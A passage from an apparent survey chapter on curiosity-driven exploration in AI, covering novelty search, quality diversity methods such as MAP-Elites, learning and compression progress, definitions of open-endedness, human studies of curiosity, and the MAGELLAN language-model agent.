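To compare attempts, the designer chooses a *behaviour descriptor*, a short list of numbers that summarises what the robot did. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) described a maze robot by its final position, so two robots that reach the same corner by different routes count as identical. A noisy television also adds no novelty under this descriptor, because a robot that stands watching static ends up in the same place whatever the screen shows.

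The algorithm compares each descriptor with those of the current population and with an *archive* of earlier ones that were highly novel when they appeared. The novelty score is the mean distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the new descriptor and $\mu_i$ is its $i$-th nearest neighbour. Suppose that earlier robots ended at (0,0), (0,3), (4,0) and (4,3), and that $k = 3$. A new robot that ends at (0,0) has neighbours at distances 0, 3 and 4, so it scores 2.33. One that ends at (4,6) scores 4.67, and one that ends far away at (12,9) scores 11.82.

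A descriptor enters the archive if its score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 6, only the robot that ends at (12,9) gets in. A second robot that ends there has a neighbour at distance zero, which lowers its score to 7.35, but it still enters. A third scores 3.33 and stays out. The place no longer counts as novel, which pushes the search elsewhere. Lehman and Stanley used 15 neighbours and squared the distances, which gives distant neighbours more weight.

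The highest scorers become the parents of new policies, and the cycle repeats. In these experiments the policies were neural networks that began small and gained nodes and connections through mutation. Simple behaviours therefore tended to appear before complicated ones, and Lehman and Stanley consider this order important. Once the population has exhausted the simple behaviours, doing anything new requires more complex networks.

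### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley tested the method in two mazes with dead ends that come close to the goal. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to walls and four that showed the general direction of the goal. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm with parents chosen by novelty, by fitness or at random. Robots that finished closer to the goal, measured in a straight line, had higher fitness. They ran each method 40 times in each maze, with up to 250,000 attempts per run.

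In the easier maze, novelty search and fitness-based search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search took 18,274 attempts on average and fitness-based search took 56,334. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. In the harder maze, the robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it. Novelty search succeeded in 39 runs, fitness-based search in three and random selection in four, so selecting for fitness worked no better than selecting at random.

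These mazes had outer walls. Lehman and Stanley then removed two walls from the harder one, so that robots could wander out into unlimited empty space. In 100 runs each, novelty search solved this maze five times and fitness-based search twice, a difference that could be due to chance. A robot outside the maze can always end somewhere new by heading off at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about corridors. Part of novelty search's success in the enclosed mazes was therefore due to the walls.

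When Lehman and Stanley changed the descriptor from the robot's last position to 200 positions along its route, the search still solved the enclosed maze without a significant loss of speed. Coarser descriptors also worked. They laid grids over the maze and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical, and only grids of two by two and four by four squares slowed the search much. Even in the worst case, four by four, the search needed 117,107 attempts on average, about three times the original figure.

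However, when the descriptor was the distance to the goal, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end and one on the open route have the same descriptor if they are equally far from the goal. A coarse grid merges only neighbouring places, so the search can still distinguish the regions it has to pass through.

The other main experiment used a simulated two-legged robot that could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. It had 15 seconds to walk, and each method had 50 runs. The fitness score was the squared distance from the start, while the descriptor recorded the robot's displacement every second. The best walkers from each run travelled an average of 4.04 metres with novelty and 2.88 metres with fitness. The best walker overall travelled 13.7 metres with novelty and 6.8 metres with fitness. More than 40 percent of the fitness runs ended with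 robots that took fewer than four steps. Under the fitness score, falling forwards may earn more than an early attempt at a walking rhythm.

This comparison is not entirely neutral, because the novelty score partly favours distance even though it contains no goal. Lehman and Stanley squared each displacement in the descriptor to match the fitness score, so differences between long walks count for more than differences between short ones. Walkers that end 1 and 2 metres from the start are 3 units apart, while walkers that end 5 and 6 metres away are 11 units apart.

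### The argument against objectives

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, argue from such results that ambitious objectives mislead search because the intermediate steps towards them, the "stepping stones", do not resemble the goal. A search for novelty collects stepping stones without knowing which ones will matter, so it can sometimes reach a goal that a direct search cannot.

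A Chinese finger trap illustrates the claim that ambitious objectives mislead. The woven tube tightens when people try to pull their fingers out, so they have to push them further in first. But Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the goal in a reasonable time, which makes it nearly true by definition that hard goals are deceptive. The particular score may also be to blame. Straight-line distance ignores walls, and a score that measured distance along the corridors would have led the robot out of every dead end. Lehman and Stanley reply that writing a better score requires knowing the route, which people rarely know when a goal is ambitious. If so, the argument applies to goals whose intermediate steps nobody can describe, and is weaker where a designer knows roughly how to get there.

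Their best evidence that stepping stones do not resemble the goal comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. Visitors could continue from each other's pictures, and the site kept every picture's ancestry. The immediate ancestors of a picture that looks like a car often look nothing like one. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, report that visitors produced a picture of a skull in 74 generations. When the researchers made that picture the target of an automated search with the same underlying algorithm, all 20 attempts, each 30,000 generations long, failed to reproduce it.

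The comparison is uneven. The visitors did not set out to make that skull, and it became a target only because they had already found it. Nobody has shown that a second group of visitors without a goal would find it again. The experiment shows that resemblance to a finished picture is a poor guide to making it, which supports the claim about stepping stones. It provides much less evidence about how often a search without a target will reach any particular thing.

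An objection to the remaining claim, that novelty collects the right stepping stones, is that most new behaviours lead nowhere. Lehman and Stanley answer that physics and walls limit what a robot can do, and that many different networks produce the same behaviour, so the number of distinct behaviours is often manageable. The opened maze shows what happens when those limits are missing. Even with limits, novelty search gets worse as problems get harder. In 360 randomly generated mazes, with ten runs per method in each, it solved significantly more than fitness or random selection. But all three methods succeeded less often as the shortest route grew longer, and few mazes with routes longer than 80 squares could be reliably solved by any of them.

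Another objection is that novelty is just one more objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective describes where the search should go, whereas novelty favours no fixed region and changes with what the search has already found. This is a fair description of the score, but the descriptor can still carry information about the goal. Someone who wants a robot to reach a place, and describes robots by where they end up, has already chosen which differences matter with that goal in mind. Lehman and Stanley also warn against reading their results as proof that novelty search is better than searching for an objective.

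### Offspring that behave differently

Novelty search may also help an agent whose task comes later, if it produces policies that are easy to change, a property called *evolvability*. In a 2013 paper, Lehman and Stanley argued that evolvability arises without any pressure to adapt when the space of behaviours has no boundary. Lineages whose offspring vary more are more likely to reach empty niches, so they come to occupy more of them.

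Real robots have limits, and once a population has reached them, there are no empty niches left. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues tested whether the effect continues after that point. They divided the space of final positions into 2,500 cells and generated 5,000 mutated offspring from each policy. *Reachability* is the share of cells that at least one offspring reaches. *Uniformity* measures how evenly the offspring are spread over those cells.

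In the hard maze and in a task where a robot arm pushes a ball, policies from novelty search scored higher on both measures than policies selected for fitness, at random, or for distance beyond the explored area. They stayed ahead long after the population had reached the boundaries. Doncieux and colleagues attribute this to the changing novelty score. When many policies reach the same area, its novelty falls and selection favours other areas again, which benefits policies whose offspring land far from their parents. To test this, they replaced the population with random policies. Evolvability quickly recovered when the set of behaviours used to compute novelty kept changing, but stayed low when they froze that set.

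This evidence is experimental, so the word "inevitable" in the title is too strong. The explanation requires that a mutation can move a policy from one novel area to another. Earlier studies of walking robots and of mazes with narrow corridors found lower evolvability under novelty search than under selection for fitness. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that policies in those tasks were too fragile for such jumps, or that the populations were too small. They also assume that varied offspring will help with a future task, which holds only if the descriptor captures differences relevant to that task. If the descriptor were a robot's final heading, for example, a robot could produce every behaviour by spinning on the spot, without exploring the maze.

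### Restricting novelty

One remedy for aimless novelty is a *minimal criterion*, a condition that a policy must meet before its novelty counts. In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, Lehman and Stanley take the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but must all survive and reproduce. In the opened maze, a designer could require the robot to finish inside the original walls. Some early policies must be able to meet the criterion, or the search has nothing to select. The criterion also reintroduces an outside judgement about which behaviours are worth having, though a much weaker one than a full objective. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) uses such a criterion to evolve mazes together with the agents that navigate them. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and routes without a behaviour descriptor or an archive.

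A minimal criterion excludes useless behaviour but does not single out remarkable behaviour. Lehman and Stanley had noticed that a maze robot can keep reaching new coordinates forever without impressing anyone watching. Their paper *Beyond Open-Endedness* (2012) therefore defines an impressive object as one that readily shows that it took significant effort to make. A page of random letters would be hard to reproduce exactly, but it does not look like the result of effort. They estimate impressiveness by how rare something is and how much effort it takes to create again. When applied to evolved pictures, these measures separated the products of different reward schemes in a way that matched intuition.

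*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) describes surprise search, which rewards a policy for ending far from where recent trends suggest the population will go. The algorithm sorts the final positions in each generation into clusters, follows the centre of each cluster over two generations, and extends its movement in a straight line. If a centre moves from (2,2) to (4,2), the algorithm predicts (6,2) next. If this is the only prediction, a robot that ends at (6,2) scores zero even if no robot has been there before, while one that returns to (2,2) scores 4, although novelty search would usually discourage that return.

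Gravina and colleagues ran 100 trials of each method in mazes of increasing difficulty. They included a version that measured distance from the current cluster centres instead of predicted ones. The table gives the number of successful runs.

| Maze | Shortest route | Surprise search | Novelty search | Clusters without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 360 units | 99 | 93 | 61 |
| Very hard | 442 units | 99 | 85 | 88 |
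| Extremely hard | 552 units | 67 | 48 | 39 |

Prediction seems to help, since clusters alone (last column) did worse in every maze. The researchers had tuned both main methods separately for these mazes, and surprise search had more settings to adjust. A further test with fixed settings in 60 generated mazes is more convincing. Surprise search had more successes in 40 percent of them, novelty search in 8 percent, and the two tied in the rest. All of this evidence comes from mazes, and Gravina and colleagues do not know why surprise search works better. One suggestion is that a population returning to an old area arrives with different and often larger networks, so it may find a way onward that it missed before.

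### Quality diversity

Novelty search does not reward improving a behaviour once it has been found. A robot that staggers to a new place scores as well as one that walks there steadily. *Quality diversity* methods look for many different behaviours and try to find the best version of each. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, contrast this with adding fitness to novelty in a single score, which pulls the search towards whichever behaviours perform best overall.

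An early method, *novelty search with local competition*, scores each policy separately on its novelty and on the share of its nearest neighbours in behaviour that perform worse than it does. A slow crawler can do well on the second score if it is the fastest crawler, even if every runner is faster.

*MAP-Elites*, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, uses a fixed grid instead of neighbours. For a two-legged walking robot, the designer might describe each policy by the share of time that each foot spends on the ground and divide both shares into ten intervals, which gives 100 bins. The algorithm tries some random policies, measures their descriptors and their quality, such as metres walked, and places each in its bin. It then picks a filled bin at random and runs a mutated copy of its policy. If the copy lands in an empty bin, it stays there. If the bin is occupied,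 the algorithm keeps the better of the two policies. It repeats this process until the budget runs out, then returns the whole grid of policies.

Suppose MAP-Elites copies a policy that walks steadily for 3 metres, and the mutated copy limps for only 1 metre. A search for distance alone would discard the limping policy, but MAP-Elites stores it if no other stored policy limps in the same way. A later policy with the same kind of limp would replace it only if it covered more than 1 metre. Because the algorithm picks all filled bins equally often, the limping policy is as likely as the steady walker to be copied and mutated next.

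The *QD score* measures how well such a search has filled the grid. If there are $t$ bins and $Q_i$ is the best quality found in bin $i$, with zero for an empty bin, then

$$\text{QD score} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} Q_i$$

A grid with policies that walk 3, 2 and 1.5 metres scores 6.5. A grid with 99 empty bins and one policy that walks 6.5 metres gets the same score, so the score should appear alongside the number of filled bins. Quality also has to be zero or more, because otherwise a new but poor behaviour would lower the score. The score also depends on the size of the bins. If the designer halves every bin, two nearly identical walkers that fell in the same bin may count separately.

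The descriptor that people care about may be a poor guide for the search. Pugh and colleagues call a descriptor *aligned* if finding new behaviours tends to lead to better ones, as finding new final positions does in a maze. Most interesting kinds of variety are not aligned. For example, creatures with different numbers of legs are worth having, but adding legs does not by itself improve walking. They tested this in three mazes with several routes to the goal. They wanted variety in the direction a robot mostly faced during each fifth of its run, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. A robot could produce all of them without reaching the goal. They proposed using two descriptors at once, facing direction for the variety they wanted and final position to help the search escape dead ends. This overcame some of the difficulty.

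Measuring quality is a problem for an agent with no task, because a score such as distance walked has to come from outside the agent. A designer can choose a more neutral measure, such as how little energy a behaviour uses, but the designer is still deciding what counts as good.

### Learning the descriptor

In most of the methods above, a person chooses the descriptor, but several researchers have tried to have it learned automatically. Antoine Cully's 2019 method, AURORA, trains a neural network to compress the robot's sensor data into a few numbers and reconstruct the data from them. These numbers serve as the descriptor, which changes as the network trains on the new behaviours found by the search. Doncieux and colleagues warn that a space of behaviours, however it is obtained, has to make sense for the tasks the robot might face. A network trained to reconstruct camera images may encode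 a large moving shadow but omit a small lamp that the robot has just learned to switch on.

*AutoQD* (2025), by Saeed Hedayatian and Stefanos Nikolaidis, describes a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action, known as its *occupancy measure*. The method passes each visited combination through a fixed set of random wave functions and averages the results over the policy's trajectories. Policies that visit similar states and take similar actions get similar averages. The method then reduces the long list of averages to a few numbers, which serve as the policy's descriptor in a quality diversity algorithm. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two policies' full lists approaches a standard statistical distance between their occupancy measures as the numbers of trajectories and wave functions grow.

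The proof guarantees only that the method measures a particular distance accurately, not that this distance matches the differences people care about. AutoQD spares the designer from naming the behaviours to look for, but the search still depends on the designer's choice of which variables describe the state, how to scale them, and how far apart two states must be to count as clearly different. If the ball's position is in metres and the robot's arm angle is in degrees, a small turn of the arm can outweigh moving the ball across the room. Reducing the list to a few numbers also discards some differences, and the quality diversity algorithm still needs a quality score.

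## Learning and compression progress

Most of the scores described so far reward an agent for encountering something unusual, even if the agent learns nothing from it. *Learning progress* is the rate at which an agent's predictions or performance improve. If this rate is the reward, an activity is interesting only while the agent is getting better at it.

Suppose the robot in the room divides its time between a lamp that flashes on a timer, a ball that it pushes around, and the screen of static. It tries to predict what each will do next. The table shows its average error for each, a while ago and now.

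| Activity | Earlier error | Current error | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp (mastered) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ball (learnable) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Static (noise) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A robot that seeks error keeps watching the static, because its predictions there never improve. If it seeks progress instead, it pushes the ball until its error stops falling, then moves on. In principle, seeking progress avoids the noisy-TV problem without estimating how random the screen is. However, like Bhaskara and Wang's method, it cannot distinguish noise from a pattern that is too hard for the robot to learn.

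### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

The simplest way to measure progress is to compare the robot's recent errors with slightly older ones, whatever it was doing. This goes wrong when the robot changes activity. If it turns from the static to the lamp, its error falls from 0.9 to 0.01. That looks like progress of 0.89, more than four times what it gets from the ball, although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that such a robot would keep switching between activities instead of practising any of them.

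Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity compares a robot's prediction errors only within the same kind of situation, and the robot works out the kinds for itself. Each example it stores records what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. At first all the examples belong to a single region. When a region holds too many, the algorithm splits it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting, choosing the cut that makes the outcomes within each part as similar as possible. Every region has its own predictor, trained only on that region's examples, and its own list of past errors.

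The progress in region $R$ is then

$$LP_R(t) = \bar e_R(t-\tau) - \bar e_R(t)$$

where $\bar e_R$ is the average of roughly the last 25 errors in the region and $\tau$ is typically 15. The clock $t$ counts only predictions in that region, so time spent elsewhere makes no difference. To choose an action, the robot lists some candidates, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the one whose region has shown the most recent progress. It also acts at random some of the time. Otherwise it might never return to a region where it once made no progress but could now learn something.

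Oudeyer and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds and had to predict its distance from a toy. High sounds made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. Middle sounds made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. Low sounds made the toy move at random. The robot tried all pitches for about 250 steps, then made mostly high sounds, and later switched to middle ones, but it rarely made low ones.

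Over 100 repetitions, the robot was about 2.6 times faster at learning to predict the effects of driving than one that acted at random. It also learned faster than one that sought the largest expected error. But in a typical run, the random robot was ahead for about the first 3,000 actions, because the curious one was still working on the easy case. Seeking progress can therefore be a poor strategy for an agent with little time.

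This robot had one sensor value and three motor values, and a single threshold on the pitch of the sound separated the random zone from most of the rest. A camera image has thousands of values, and probably no threshold on a single pixel would separate playing with a ball from watching static. A physical robot dog on a baby's play mat also moved from easier to harder activities, but it too chose among only a few settings for turning its head, hitting and biting.

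### Progress on goals the agent sets itself

An agent can also track its progress in achieving goals. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define this *competence progress* as the increase in the probability of success after $k$ further attempts:

$$LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g)$$

Here $P_t(g)$ is the probability that the agent achieves goal $g$ with the policy it has after $t$ attempts. If ten more tries would raise the robot's chance of getting the ball into a corner from 0.2 to 0.5, its progress on that goal is 0.3. Progress on an impossible goal, such as getting the ball through the wall, stays at zero.

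The agent doesn't know $P_{t+k}(g)$ when it chooses a goal, so most methods use its past improvement, $P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g)$, as a substitute. This can overstate or understate how much the agent still has to gain. A goal whose success rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.9 has a past improvement of 0.7, but only 0.1 is left to gain. A goal the agent has never tried has no past improvement, even if the agent could learn it in a few minutes. Some methods use the absolute value of the change, so that an agent will practise a goal again if its success rate has dropped from 0.9 to 0.6.

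### Compression progress

Prediction error is a flawed measure of knowledge because a model that stores its entire history makes no errors on that history. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Schmidhuber therefore also counts the model's size. The total description length $C(p,h)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the predictor $p$ plus the number needed to correct its mistakes about the history $h$.

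Suppose the robot has recorded for 1,000 steps whether the lamp was on, which takes 1,000 bits uncompressed. It then notices that the lamp lights on every third step, with ten exceptions. If a program for this rule takes 50 bits and locating each exception takes about 10 bits, the total falls to about 150 bits. The saving of about 850 bits is the *compression progress*. For a single randomly flickering pixel, the robot could copy the whole record into its model and make no more mistakes, but that would only move the 1,000 bits into the model without reducing the total.

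Schmidhuber's intrinsic reward is

$$r_{\text{int}}(t+1) = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

where $p_t$ is the old model, $p_{t+1}$ is the updated one, and $h_{t+1}$ is the history including the latest observation. Both models have to describe the same history. If each were tested only on its own period, the agent could seem to improve just because recent events were easier to predict, which is the mistake the switching robot made.

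A variant adds the logarithm of the model's running time to the description length. Saving one bit then improves the score as much as halving the running time, so a model that becomes ten bits shorter but 1,024 times slower keeps the same score.

Schmidhuber uses the principle to explain science, art, music and jokes, all of which can reveal a regularity that the observer had missed. The systems he and his colleagues built between 1990 and 2002 were much more modest and looked at only part of the history, since testing a model on all of it takes longer as the history grows. The length of the shortest possible description of a history, its *Kolmogorov complexity*, cannot be computed in general. An agent can therefore be rewarded only for regularities that its learning method can find.

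### Open-endedness

An agent in a small room eventually stops making learning progress. To keep making progress, it needs a continuing supply of material that is new to it and that it can still learn from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) uses these two conditions to define *open-endedness*.

In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, papers or policies, and an observer tries to predict them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is *novel* if, for an observer who stops learning at any point, there is always a harder artifact to come:

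$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the earlier artifacts always makes a later one easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended for an observer if later artifacts are harder to predict from what the observer has seen so far, and if seeing more artifacts makes the future ones easier to predict. For example, both conditions hold if an observer who has seen $t$ artifacts always predicts artifact $T$ with an error of $T-t$. After three artifacts, the observer has an error of 2 on the fifth and 7 on the tenth. Seeing the fourth reduces these errors to 1 and 6, and this drop of 1 in each error is learning progress.

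Static fails the novelty condition because no later frame is harder to predict than an earlier one. The learnability condition rules out a television that keeps switching at random between unrelated channels, since watching the old channels doesn't help predict the next one. Barto and colleagues distinguish novelty from surprise, and they would call this kind of novelty surprise because it depends on prediction.

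Under this definition, open-endedness depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but learn nothing from them, an engineering student would find them new and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would understand them but find nothing new. The observer also chooses how to measure error, and so decides which features are interesting. The observer must choose this measure before knowing the system, because otherwise it could ignore the system's artifacts and judge ones it had made up.

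The learnability condition is very strict, since a reader of an encyclopedia who forgets one early article could violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which the error only has to be unlikely to rise. A system can also be open-ended without having explored everything. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a program that taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level, as open-ended for human experts, but researchers later found strategies that beat reimplementations of its successor AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

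### Predicting progress before the effort

Learning progress is an awkward guide to what to do next because an agent can measure it only after doing the learning. An agent choosing among a million possible activities cannot practise each one to find out which are worthwhile.

An agent can learn to predict progress from features of a situation. In an example from Schmidhuber, each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains noise. An agent rewarded for progress soon learns to open the next red box, although it has never seen what is inside. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Vincent Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain why predicting progress is hard in general. The quantity being predicted changes as the agent learns, each measurement of it may require a whole round of training, and after training on many examples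 it is hard to tell which of them helped. They ask whether progress so far can indicate future progress even when the agent knows nothing about the content.

To study this, they treat the agent's compressed history together with a new object as one string of bits, $x$. Let $K^r(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ within $r$ steps. Plotting $K^r(x)$ against $r$ gives a *complexity-runtime profile*, a curve that starts near the length of the string and falls whenever extra computing time makes a shorter program usable. For example, a long string of digits of pi looks random when computing time is short, and the quickest program just prints it. Given enough time, a short program can calculate the digits, so the curve drops sharply. Each drop is a breakthrough, and the agent tries to predict from the part of the curve it has seen whether another will follow.

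The main result depends on how long ago the last drop was. If it came at effort $\hat m$ and the agent has now reached effort $t$, the probability of any further drop is

$$2^{-(t-\hat m) + O(\log n)}$$

where $n$ is the length of the string. The expected further compression follows the same formula. Ignoring the second term, 10 units without a breakthrough cut the chance of another to about one in 1,000, and 20 units cut it to about one in a million. The size and number of the earlier drops hardly matter.

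The proof relies on counting strings. Suppose the best description found so far has $\hat k$ bits, of which $\hat m$ describe structure and the rest describe random detail. About $2^{\hat k-\hat m}$ strings fit the observed curve and have no further drop. If a string has another drop still to come, its structure takes up at least $t$ bits, which leaves fewer bits for random detail, so there are only about $2^{\hat k-t}$ such strings. Dividing the second number by the first gives $2^{-(t-\hat m)}$.

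The units of effort here are bits of complexity, not hours or training steps. An effort of $t$ bits corresponds to the longest time that any program of $t$ bits can run before it halts. This time, known as the Busy Beaver function, grows faster than any computable function. A learner that has been stuck for a week may therefore have made almost no progress along this scale. For a string of a million bits, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so the $O(\log n)$ term could also cancel a stagnation of 20 bits or more.

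### The effect of the prior

The result also depends on the *prior*, the probability that the agent gives each string before seeing it. Under the *length prior*, this probability depends only on the string's length. The *algorithmic prior* favours strings that short programs can produce. The *speed prior* also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

The length prior and the algorithmic prior give the same exponential decline, but the algorithmic prior gives much higher expected progress. Suppose the best description so far has 500 bits and the agent has reached an effort of 300. Another drop is about 199 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior, and if one occurs, it averages about 100 bits instead of 2. Expected progress is therefore nearly 10,000 times as large, enough to offset about 13 bits of stagnation. Under the speed prior, the probability of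 another drop is close to zero. Herrmann and Schmidhuber attribute this partly to the enormous running times in the theory.

### Tests on small programs

Since nobody can run programs for Busy Beaver times, they checked the trend in three simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. A 2-tag system repeatedly deletes the first two symbols of a word and adds a string to the end, determined by the first deleted symbol. Rule 110 updates each cell in a row of black and white cells according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Brainfuck is a programming language with eight instructions, of which they used seven.

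They ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps. This came to about 120 million programs for the tag systems, 34 million for Rule 110 and 2.3 billion for Brainfuck. For each output produced by several programs with different running times, they could draw a profile and measure how much compression remained after each point. In all three systems, the average remaining compression shrank as the number of steps since the last drop grew. It was higher under the algorithmic prior than under the length prior, as the theory predicts. Under the speed prior, it was higher than the theory predicts, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

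These tests use ordinary running time, which makes them more relevant to practice than the theorem, but they don't involve learning. Exhaustive search finds the shortest program for each time limit, while a neural network follows a single path through training and may miss a regularity that a better learner would find. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think it reasonable to assume that a good learner stays close to the ideal curve, but they do not test this. Their programs also have at most 11 Brainfuck instructions, so the outputs have little room for a long series of discoveries.

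Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that in real subjects, such as biology or the study of weather, each discovery tends to open up new questions, so a long record of progress might be a better guide than the date of the last success. The tests also don't compare ways of choosing what to learn. To show that recency is a useful rule, an experiment would have to compare how much an agent learns when it chooses by recency with how much another learns when it chooses by a different rule, such as the size of recent progress.

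### What people choose to practise

People may also follow learning progress, which would explain why they often prefer moderately difficult things, since they tend to improve fastest at these. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, propose a feedback loop in which progress makes people curious and curiosity helps them learn. As evidence that curiosity helps people learn, they cite a study in which people better remembered the answers to trivia questions they had been curious about.

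The most direct test of the first half is an online game in which 382 people chose among four families of cartoon monsters. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, asked players to guess which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, the answer depended on the only feature that varied. The next family had an extra, irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on two features together. In the last, the preferences were random, so there was nothing to learn. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, players had 250 free choices.

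Players who could do as they liked chose the easiest family 33 percent of the time and the random family, the only one they could not master, 23 percent of the time. Players who were told to learn as much as possible and to expect a test chose the random family 37 percent of the time, more than the 25 percent expected from choosing evenly. They learned slightly more overall, but many of them wasted effort on the random family. Their preference for it is hard to explain if people simply choose the family they learn most from.

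Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices with a score for each family $i$:

$$U_i = w_{PC} \cdot PC_i + w_{LP} \cdot LP_i$$

$PC_i$ is the share of correct guesses over the last 15 rounds with that family, and $LP_i$ is the change between the earlier and later parts of those rounds. This model described the choices of more than 70 percent of players in both groups better than models based only on accuracy, only on progress, or on chance.

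This shows that progress affected people's choices, but not that it generally attracted them. The average weight on progress was only 0.08 in the free group and 0.06 in the other, while individuals typically differed by more than 0.6. Many players must have had weights near or below zero. Progress is also hard to measure over so few rounds. If someone guesses at random, the difference between their accuracy in seven rounds and in the next eight has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, so the random family would often have seemed to be getting easier.

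Among players whose choices mainly followed progress, 64 percent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 percent of those who mainly sought out low accuracy. The first group also spent less time on the random family. The researchers formed these groups from the players' own choices, so some other difference between the players may explain part of the gap.

Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found similar results in younger learners. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, 102 children guessed where cartoon characters were hiding. They tended to choose characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress, and the children more interested in progress learned better. But *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search* describes adults who moved gradually from easy games to harder ones while also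 trying the hardest, even when these were far beyond their ability. The adults may have wanted to know what was available, which a reward for progress alone doesn't capture.

*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that people's curiosity did not depend on how much effort they expected to need. This also complicates the view that curiosity follows the expected rate of learning, because a slower route to the same knowledge should then be less attractive.

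### Predicting progress for a language-model agent

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that language models choose goals differently from people, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that such models can identify where they could still improve. Instead of having a language model pick its own goals, MAGELLAN trains a predictor on the agent's successes and failures.

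The agent is a small language model with 248 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It acts in Little-Zoo, a world described entirely in text, where it can pick up objects, use water to grow plants, use plants to raise herbivores, and use herbivores to raise carnivores. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects, so "Grow lion" is impossible if the set doesn't include water. Gaven and colleagues gave the agent 25,000 goals, of which 80 percent were impossible and only 0.1 percent (about 25) involved carnivores.

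Testing the agent on every goal at regular intervals would take far too long. Recording only the results of goals it has practised is cheap, but it gives no information about the others. MAGELLAN uses a second copy of the language model, which reads a goal and estimates the agent's chance of success. Because similar descriptions get similar internal representations, a success with one plant also raises the estimate for other plants. The method keeps older versions of this predictor and measures progress as

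$$\lvert C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g) \rvert$$

where $C$ is the estimated chance of success. The agent then picks goals in proportion to this number, apart from a share of random choices that falls from 100 to 20 percent during training.

After 500,000 attempts, the MAGELLAN agent succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in every category of possible goals. No other method did so without categories supplied by an expert. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's estimates of its success rate were off by 0.11 on average. They were least accurate for goals involving carnivores, where the average error was 0.30. The method that tracked each goal separately was off by 0.53 on average because its estimate for any new goal was zero.

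A method with expert categories learned faster still, because it put all the impossible goals in a single group and could easily ignore them. The difference matters most when the agent is not improving at anything, because every estimate of progress is then zero and MAGELLAN has to choose goals at random until it finds a learnable one. At the start, about 1 in 1,000 random choices is a carnivore goal.

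MAGELLAN also measures only past change, but it can extend that measurement to goals the agent hasn't tried. Its agent favours goals with large recent changes, whereas Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory gives weight to how recently the last breakthrough happened. The two rules overlap in practice, because an improvement no longer affects MAGELLAN's measurement once it is older than the saved predictors. Gaven and colleagues tested their method only with small models in this one predictable world, and they advise against generalising the results to open-ended learning in the real world.

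## Diversity as being able to tell skills apart

An agent that uses learning progress to choose what to practise can still end up with several skills that do the same thing. One could check for this by testing whether an observer can identify a skill from only the states it visits. Suppose one skill sends a robot to the north-east corner of a room and another sends it to the south-west corner. An observer who sees the robot in one of these corners can tell which skill it used. If both skills lead to the north-east corner, the observer can only guess.

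### Empowerment

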